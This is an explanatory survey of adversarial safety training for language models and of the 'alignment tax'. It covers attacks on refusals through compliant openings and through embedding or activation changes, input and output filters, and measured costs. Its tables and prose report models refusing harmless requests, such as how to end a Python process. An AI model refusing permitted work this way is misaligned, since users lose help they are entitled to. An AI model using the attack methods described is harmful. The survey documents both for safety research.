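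A language model also produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Training on a fixed refusal teaches the model how to start refusing, but not what to do once it has started to comply. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) proves that two models can have the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, shared parameters link the two, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

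A model that refused every request would satisfy an objective that rewards only safety, just as a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. The training methods below therefore add a term to keep the model useful. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the term's effect on Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 250 harmless requests. The model complied with 75.6% of them when trained with the term, and with none when the term was removed for one round of training.

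### Measuring the cost in three ways

Researchers measure lost usefulness with capability tests, preference win rates and measures of over-refusal. Capability tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. A win rate is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. To measure over-refusal, researchers count refusals of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. XSTest, a common test of this kind, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program.

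Any one measure of performance can miss serious damage. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B after one form of adversarial training. Its average accuracy on six general tests rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, but its compliance fell from 98% to 18% on 50 XSTest prompts and from 98.9% to 85% on everyday instructions. Multiple-choice tests often score the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, so a model that would refuse to answer in conversation may still score just as well on them.

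Over-refusal figures also depend on who grades the answers. Coalson and Hong found that Llama-3-8B with no added defence complied with 98% of XSTest prompts. For the same model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues reported 80%, and Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) reported 66% in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Coalson and Hong looked for refusal keywords, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues also counted indirect refusals. Changes measured within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons of scores from different papers.

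Prompts like those in XSTest are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If 1% of a service's requests resemble harmful ones, and training makes the model refuse an additional half of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.5 percentage points. The increase would be larger for a nurse or a security engineer, whose questions resemble harmful ones much more often.

The comparisons start from chat models that had already had ordinary safety training, so they leave out any capability lost at that earlier stage. They also mostly use open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the performance loss may be different for the much larger models of late 2026.

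### Training on embeddings and internal activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the training objective as

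$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, and δ* is the change to those embeddings, within a radius ε for each token, that makes a harmful answer most probable. The first term makes the harmful answer less probable and a safe answer more probable under that change. The second keeps the model useful by continuing to train it on ordinary conversations, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

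Most of the altered embeddings don't match any real text, and only someone running the model on their own hardware could supply them. Training against them may therefore be conservative. The set also leaves out distant rewordings that any user could type.

Latent adversarial training alters a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, describe it as two alternating steps. The first finds a change to the activations that leads the model to comply with a harmful request, and the second trains the model to refuse while that change is applied. Their own version also penalises divergence between the new model's answers to harmless prompts and the original model's, to preserve usefulness.

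Coalson and Hong compared both kinds of training. The table gives percentages, except for conversation quality, which a judge model scored out of 10. Attack success is an average over six attacks.

| Model and training | Attack success | General accuracy | XSTest compliance | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.9 | 61.2 | 98 | 6.4 |
| Embeddings | 3.0 | 62.1 | 18 | 5.3 |
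| Activations | 2.0 | 59.1 | 60 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 47.5 | 67.5 | 100 | 6.8 |
| Embeddings | 6.6 | 66.9 | 72 | 6.2 |
| Activations | 3.2 | 67.2 | 74 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 28.5 | 68.4 | 94 | 7.0 |
| Embeddings | 1.0 | 65.4 | 58 | 6.0 |
| Activations | 0.6 | 68.2 | 86 | 6.2 |

General accuracy falls by at most 3 points, while XSTest compliance falls by 8 to 80 points. Training on activations does better than training on embeddings on nearly every measure here.

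Fu and Wang found large losses in win rate after training on embeddings. Against an older OpenAI model, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 91.1% to 77.1%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Their theory links uneven singular values in the embedding matrix to weaker robustness, so they added a penalty on this unevenness. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1% instead of 36.7%, and average attack success rose only from 7.6% to 10.9%. But they also reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1, so part of the recovery may come from weaker safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same changes lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

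Chen and colleagues suggest that latent training protects too narrowly because each step uses a single change that leads to one kind of harmful answer. Their method searches for many changes at once and rewards strong effects that differ from each other. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers over seven attacks on a scale from 0 to 100, not a success rate. The win rate is against the original model, so 50% means equal quality.

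| Model and training | Harmfulness | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 79.4 | 50 | 5.6 |
| One change per step | 10.2 | 75.1 | 47.5 | 21.5 |
| Many changes | 4.1 | 76.8 | 48.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 63.9 | 50 | 10.0 |
| One change per step | 6.6 | 61.9 | 46.3 | 38.4 |
| Many changes | 4.2 | 63.1 | 47.6 | 19.5 |

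The broader set of changes gave more protection and reduced usefulness less on all three measures. In image classifiers, by contrast, a larger radius lowers accuracy. The figures probably understate over-refusal, though, because the training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same collection as the test.

### Training on more wordings

Hu and colleagues trace many remaining failures to the requests used in training. Robust training can fail because it misses the worst change near each training request, or because the requests cover too little of natural language. Embedding-based methods address only the first problem. Hu and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning.

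Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a second language model to write varied prompts for 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. It keeps 16 prompts for each and changes their embeddings in the most damaging direction. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid e(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid e(x)+\delta)}\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Big[D\big(p_{0}(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

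where x in the first term is a generated prompt, p₀ is the model before this training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term preserves usefulness by keeping the answers to ordinary prompts close to the original ones. Hu and colleagues set no radius for δ and limit only the number of steps in the search, so the set that the model trains against has no stated boundary.

In the next table, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of the five attacks tested gets the model to comply. This is a much harder test for the model than an average over attacks. All figures are percentages.

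| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU accuracy | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Embeddings only | 88 | 63.7 | 46.4 |
| Distributional | 36 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 74.8 |
| Embeddings only | 93 | 78.7 | 54.4 |
| Distributional | 18 | 77.3 | 46.4 |

The varied prompts cut attack success on Llama-3-8B by more than half, with no further loss on either measure of usefulness. On Qwen2.5-14B, they lowered compliance by another eight points, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

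The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 generated prompts least likely to produce a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 22% for the 16 most likely, at equal compliance. Training on prompts that would rarely cause harm did little good, which fits the advice from robust optimization to build the uncertainty set around what can actually happen.

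### Learning from the model's own refusals

Adversarial self-distillation, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced in October 2026, trains the model on answers that it produces itself under attack. A student model receives the attacked request x̃ and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the original request x, sometimes with an instruction to refuse it. At each position in the student's answer, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. In simplified form, the objective is

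$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde x, y_{<t}),\,p_{0}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{benign}}$$

where y is the student's answer and y_{<t} is the part written before position t. The first term uses only answers that a judge model considers harmful. If the student has started to comply and the teacher would turn back at that point, the student learns to turn back too. The loss resembles TRADES, which penalises a change in an image classifier's output under attack. The usefulness term makes the same comparison on harmless prompts, with student and teacher both seeing the same text.

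Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested their models and the released distributional models with the same attacks and graders. The table gives percentages, and a request again counts as a failure if any attack succeeds.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU accuracy | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
| Distributional | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 |
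| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 |
| Distributional | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that self-distillation reduced MMLU accuracy by less than a point on both models, but they acknowledge that over-refusal remains a substantial drawback. The trained Qwen model failed to comply with more than two thirds of the harmless XSTest prompts.

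The model's mistakes often involved harmless sentences with alarming words. Its refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts containing words with two meanings, and from 4% to 64% on prompts containing figures of speech. Nearly all of these refusals were indirect. In one case, the model called ending a Python process inappropriate but then gave the commands for it. A user would still get the answer in that case, so the compliance figure overstates the loss of information, though not the loss of quality.

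Qwen's harmless training prompts were all ordinary conversations, while half of Llama's were borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Llama's compliance ended slightly above that of distributional training, and Qwen's ended 19 points below it. The models also differed in other settings, so this does not prove that the borderline prompts helped.

Self-distillation also changed how Qwen refused. Self-distilled Qwen still refused in a substantial share of cases when the researchers started its answer with a few compliant words. The distributional model almost never refused directly after eight such tokens, and mostly produced broken text. Of that model's 100,000 answers to harmful requests, 99.7% were the same sentence.

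The same distributional Qwen model had an attack success rate of 18% in Hu and colleagues' tests and 44% here. One attack, which had a different implementation and budget in the two sets of tests, accounts for most of the difference. A low measured rate does not guarantee robustness, because stronger attacks may exist.

### How much over-refusal is avoidable

Some of the over-refusal in these experiments comes from the settings and training data. Coalson and Hong trained Gemma-2-2B with their own method and varied λ, the weight on usefulness. Raising λ from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless prompts from 40.8% to 94.5%, while average attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of the change came below λ = 1.

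In many models, refusal depends so heavily on one internal feature that disabling it removes most of the protection. Coalson and Hong repeatedly find such a feature, switch it off, and train the model to refuse without it, so that refusal comes to depend on several features. To preserve usefulness, they add a divergence penalty on harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, general accuracy from 61.2% to 61.0%, and XSTest compliance from 98% to 92%.

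That is a far smaller loss than training on embeddings or activations caused in the same model. However, Coalson and Hong trained on 200 other XSTest prompts, so their model had already seen similar questions. Compliance also fell from 72% to 46% on Llama-2-7B, and from 100% to 76% on Gemma-2-9B. Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones appears to help, but a test drawn from the same source doesn't show how well the benefit extends to other harmless requests.

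### Redwood Research's injury filter

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its output with a separate filter. Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on stories in which no character should get hurt. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, they wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never continued a story in a way that injured someone. They hoped it would be the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability.

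Adversarial training doubled the time contractors with software tools needed to find a failure, from about 13 minutes to 26, but the system was still far from free of failures.

Ziegler and colleagues found that they could set very cautious thresholds for rejecting sentences without significantly affecting the quality of the filtered stories. The filters still made mistakes like those of later chat models. Ziegler and colleagues report that all four versions of the filter wrongly rejected the sentence "He stated that it didn't hurt, so they continued to practice", probably because it mentions pain.

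Redwood Research later said it had fallen short of its aim and that its first account of the results had been too positive. The experiment is useful mainly as an early measurement of how much protection a substantial effort produced.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built narrower filters meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe writing a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and using language models to generate training examples from it. One filter checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

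In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, no participant found a single strategy that extracted detailed answers to all ten target questions from the first prototype, but it refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version refused over 95% of attack attempts not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

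*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already calculated. For a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter filter. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter, whose output is combined with the probe's to make the decision.

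The table compares their systems, with computation measured relative to the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that works on more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computation added (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads input and output together | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
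| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older filters' computation, not of the whole model's. If those filters added about 24% to the model's computation, as in the 2025 paper, the new system adds a little under 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests.

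The evidence for greater robustness is also limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and if attempts are independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

Even so, this system refused only about one real request in 2,000, while Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Violence is common in fiction, but few ordinary requests come near weapons chemistry, so a filter with that narrower purpose has fewer chances to reject something harmless. The system protects against only the small set of harms its developer chose, which keeps refusals rare but leaves other harms unfiltered.

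The attacks that got through often made the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older design, and the model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore receive less accurate help, though a future attack might do less damage to the answers.

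### Adapters that developers can turn up or down

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In *Constitutional Adapters* (September 2026), Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters on about 18,000 synthetic documents that show an AI behaving according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They also trained a matching adapter on documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted its effect to remove changes that came only from the documents' style. Neither set of documents contained harmful requests or attacks.

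On Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting adapters raised the rate of successful defence by about 30 points in tests where an attacker adapts over a long conversation. They also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points at the default strength. Refusal steering, a simpler method that pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with refusing, raised those refusals by a similar amount but gave less than a third of the protection in those conversations. Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, while coding and tool use got somewhat worse.

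A safety instruction at the start of the conversation caused fewer unnecessary refusals and worked about as well against simple attacks. Its protection faded when a long text separated it from the harmful request, and the model eventually did worse than with no instruction. An adapter acts on every token, so its effect did not fade in this way.

Developers can change an adapter's strength while the model is in use. They could keep it low for most users and raise it in conversations that a monitor has flagged, so that most users would get fewer refusals than if it were always high. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attacks designed against the adapter itself.

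The refusal figures for adapters and classifiers are not directly comparable. The 10 to 18 points were measured on prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them, while the 0.05% was measured on all traffic. Adapters are also meant to improve behaviour broadly, including when nobody has made a harmful request.

### What can be certified

None of the defences above comes with a certificate for the full model. The verifiers used for image classifiers took three days to check 10,000 small images on a seven-layer network, so models with billions of parameters are far too large for them. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, but it works by a vote over labels. It could certify a filter's decision to allow or block a text, but not an open-ended answer, which has no label to vote on.

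A filter can have a deterministic guarantee against a narrow set of changes to a request. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end of a request. The developer runs the filter on the received text and on each version with 1 to 20 tokens cut from the end, and refuses the request if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags the original, adding up to 20 tokens cannot get it through.

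This guarantee makes unnecessary refusals more likely, because a harmless request has 21 chances to trigger the filter. If each check were wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would refuse 2.1% of harmless requests. Neighbouring versions are similar, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The computation grows much faster if the added tokens can appear anywhere in the text. For a text of 100 tokens with up to three additions, the filter has to check 166,751 versions.

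The guarantee also covers only requests that the filter recognises in their original form. A reworded request counts as a new original, and the proof does not show that the filter will recognise it. To certify a model against all rewordings, someone would first have to define the set of texts that make the same request.

Several of the training methods have theorems that are weaker than a certificate. Fu and Wang prove that training with a larger radius in embedding space improves a bound on error under attack, but only for linear transformers that solve regression problems. Hu and colleagues bound the difference between the worst-case loss on generated prompts and on natural ones by 2Mε. Here M is the largest possible loss, and ε, which is unknown for real language, is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts.

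Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, after any opening, the student's chance of returning to a refusal differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the total divergence between their possible continuations. If the teacher returns to a refusal 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student does so at least 85% of the time. At K = 2 the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound applies to each attacked request separately, so a small K on the attacks used in training does not limit how much the student and teacher can differ under a new attack.

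## The alignment tax and what has been measured

The idea that aligned AI systems carry a penalty is older than the term "alignment tax". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *aligning adds time* (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One takes every shortcut to build a superintelligent AI, while the other hurries but takes enough care to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned one. Yudkowsky expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would need at least three; if it took ten, at least twelve.

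Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions didn't matter, and NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. Careful engineers also have to strengthen every part of a system, because they don't know beforehand which part will fail. None of these analogies measures an AI project.

According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the phrase first appears in a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent, so the tax was lost capability rather than lost time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry describes two responses. One is to get developers to accept the tax, and the other is to reduce it by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making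 other algorithms easier to align.

### Performance, development and time to deployment

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the researcher time, computing power and human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release.

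Leike's figures come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike roughly guessed that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model in three by reusing data and code.

Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance in money. If an aligned model needs T% more computation to perform as well as an unaligned one, the tax is T%. Suppose an unaligned model solves 64% of a set of equally hard problems, an aligned model solves 40%, and a program can check whether an answer is correct. If the aligned model makes two independent attempts at each problem, at least one is correct 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. It matches the unaligned model with twice the computation, so the tax is 100%.

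If the model needs four attempts on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, the average number of attempts is

$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 4=1.3$$

and the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case because it counts all four attempts, including the one that the model would have made anyway.

By the same measure, the story generator in Redwood Research's experiment had an alignment tax of 100% to 150%, since it needed two to two and a half attempts for each sentence that the filters accepted. But the conversion doesn't work for every loss. A model that has lost a fact may not produce it in any number of attempts, and extra attempts help little if nobody can tell which answer is best.

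The size of a performance tax also depends on the baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop from the model's performance before safety training, and counts no tax if performance stays the same or rises. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead starts from finished models, removes the internal direction that controls refusal, and treats the altered model as the unaligned one. This is a good way to measure how much refusal lowers performance, but it can't detect anything the model lost during safety training, because both versions lack it.

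### Early measurements

OpenAI found that training InstructGPT lowered its scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining text into the later training recovered most but not all of the loss. The tax was negative when measured by human preference. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and received worked examples in its prompt. That comparison doesn't measure how much usefulness is lost when a model refuses legitimate requests.

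*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the tax, in 2021. In Anthropic's early experiments, small models did worse on standard tests after being trained to be helpful and harmless, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines a model's parameters from before and after alignment, but a small loss remained.

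### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning ability in s1.1-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, drawn from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal gives every question the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain gives each question a long chain of thought written for it.

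The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that got a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

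Reasoning training made the model much more capable and much more harmful. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy fell below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and left the model almost twice as harmful as it was before reasoning training. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs.

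Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment can't establish that, because neither safety dataset included ordinary problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability. DirectRefusal may simply have taught the model to think briefly about everything. AIME24, one of the three tests, has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss on it amounts to three problems.

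The loss varied between models too. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model lost only one point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data did less damage because a related DeepSeek model had generated it. The safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Leike's other two taxes were tiny in this experiment. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips, so a method that is easy to develop and quick to apply can still greatly reduce performance.

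### How safety training overwrites other abilities

A common explanation for the alignment tax is that the same parameters support both safe behaviour and general abilities. Safety training changes them to reduce harmful answers, and nothing in the safety data penalises any resulting loss of general abilities. Machine-learning researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat it as one important source of the tax and acknowledge others, including poor data and badly calibrated refusals.

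Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on general ability i, such as answering factual questions. If an update changes the parameters by a small amount Δθ, that loss becomes approximately

$$L_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)\;\approx\;L_i(\theta)+g_i\cdot\Delta\theta$$

An update perpendicular to gᵢ therefore leaves the ability almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues calculate the gradients for a few general abilities and remove from each safety update the part that lies along them. If u₁, …, u_M are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span those gradients, the safety gradient g becomes

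$$\tilde g \;=\; g-\sum_{j=1}^{M}(g\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient of the general loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the safety loss is (−3, 4). An ordinary safety training step of size η changes the parameters by (3η, −4η), which lowers the safety loss by about 25η but raises the general loss by about 3η. Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient, leaving (0, 4). A step with the same η then lowers the safety loss by only about 16η but, to a first-order approximation, leaves the general loss unchanged.

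The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the model does, so Sun and colleagues recalculate the general gradients every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training. They need only 100 to 200 examples for each ability.

Tests of the method used about 10,000 safety examples. The model first learned to imitate safe answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests, and higher scores are safer. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

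| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With model merging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| With projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Mixing in general data and merging both recovered some of the lost ability but made the model less safe. Projection recovered nearly all of the loss on IFEval and SimpleQA without lowering the StrongREJECT score, though it had the lowest MMLU score in the table. On Llama-3.1-8B, projection recovered only about 60% of the loss on IFEval, and the StrongREJECT score fell from 99.9 to 94.5.

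Projection protects the abilities that the developer thought to include. In another test on Qwen, using examples of helpful answers alone left SimpleQA accuracy at 1.9%, while using examples about truthfulness raised it to 3.2%, close to the original 3.3%. Projection also adds to the development tax, since imitation training took 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. Mixing in general data took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

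### Updates that leave ordinary activations unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect each layer's output instead of a few overall losses. They run general text through the model and collect the activations that enter a layer as the columns of a matrix K. If the layer has weights W and safety training adds a change Δ, the layer's output on that text is

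$$(W+\Delta)K \;=\; WK+\Delta K$$

The output stays the same if ΔK = 0. For example, if the third number in every column of K is zero, training can change the weights that multiply that number without affecting the layer's output on the general text. Harmful requests may produce activations in which the third number is not zero, so the model can still learn to treat them differently.

Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues allow updates along directions that the general text hardly uses, and some interference remains. A larger sample of general text leaves fewer such directions. When they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe.

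With 1,000 examples, the method lowered Llama-3-8B's compliance with HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, from 7.5% to 0.2%. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. The largest loss on the seven general tests was 2.9 points, in the win rate for following instructions. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and no general score fell by more than 0.1 points.

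The projection used little computation. A training step on Llama-3-8B took 84.8 seconds with the projection, compared with 81.2 without protection and 108.5 with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

Other researchers have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or using safety examples with shorter chains of thought, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*.

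### Adding safety earlier in training

Developers can also reduce forgetting by teaching safe behaviour while the model is still learning its general abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well.

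They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents did so 9% of the time. The documents covered similar scenarios, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. After both models received the same further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other.

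Average accuracy on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the documents were added to training. Adding them only in the last 1% of base training caused one of the smaller drops, and after further training the model was almost as well aligned as one that had seen them throughout.

Scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of practical reasoning where guessing scores about 50%, fell from 66% to 55% when documents were present throughout. MMLU accuracy fell from 53% to 47% when documents were added late. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs to find out how much of these drops was due to chance.

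*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model writes its own training documents and chains of thought for a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. For both kinds of prompt, it works out what the user wants, what knowledge is relevant and what the consequences of an answer might be. This is meant to make safety depend on the same reasoning as other tasks, so that later training is less likely to erase it.

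The new stage greatly improved base models that had received no instruction training. Those models do badly on many tests because they haven't learned to answer questions properly, so it is fairer to compare models after fine-tuning. The table gives average percentages for Qwen3 models after fine-tuning on equal amounts of safety and general data.

| Parameters | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, mid-trained | Utility, ordinary | Utility, mid-trained |
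|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.2 | 8.9 | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| 4 billion | 10.8 | 5.5 | 65.6 | 74.9 |
| 8 billion | 12.6 | 3.4 | 73.6 | 78.1 |

By these figures the tax is negative, but only a quarter of the prompts in the extra stage were unsafe and the stage also included general tasks, so the gain in utility doesn't show that learning safety made the models more capable. When the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model instead learned from answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, its utility was 78.3%, about the same as the mid-trained model's, but its attack success rate was three times as high, at 10.5%.

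Zhao and colleagues also varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total data fixed. Attack success remained high when there were no unsafe prompts. It fell to zero when all the prompts were unsafe, but over-refusal rose sharply and utility dropped.

The clearest benefit was that safety survived later training. Using only general tasks in reinforcement learning, rather than a mixture of general and safety tasks, lowered the final safety score of the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model by 13.2 points and that of the mid-trained model by 1.4 points. A developer whose model stays safe through later training has less need to repeat safety training after each update, which would reduce the development and time-to-deployment taxes.

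### Average safety and worst-case safety

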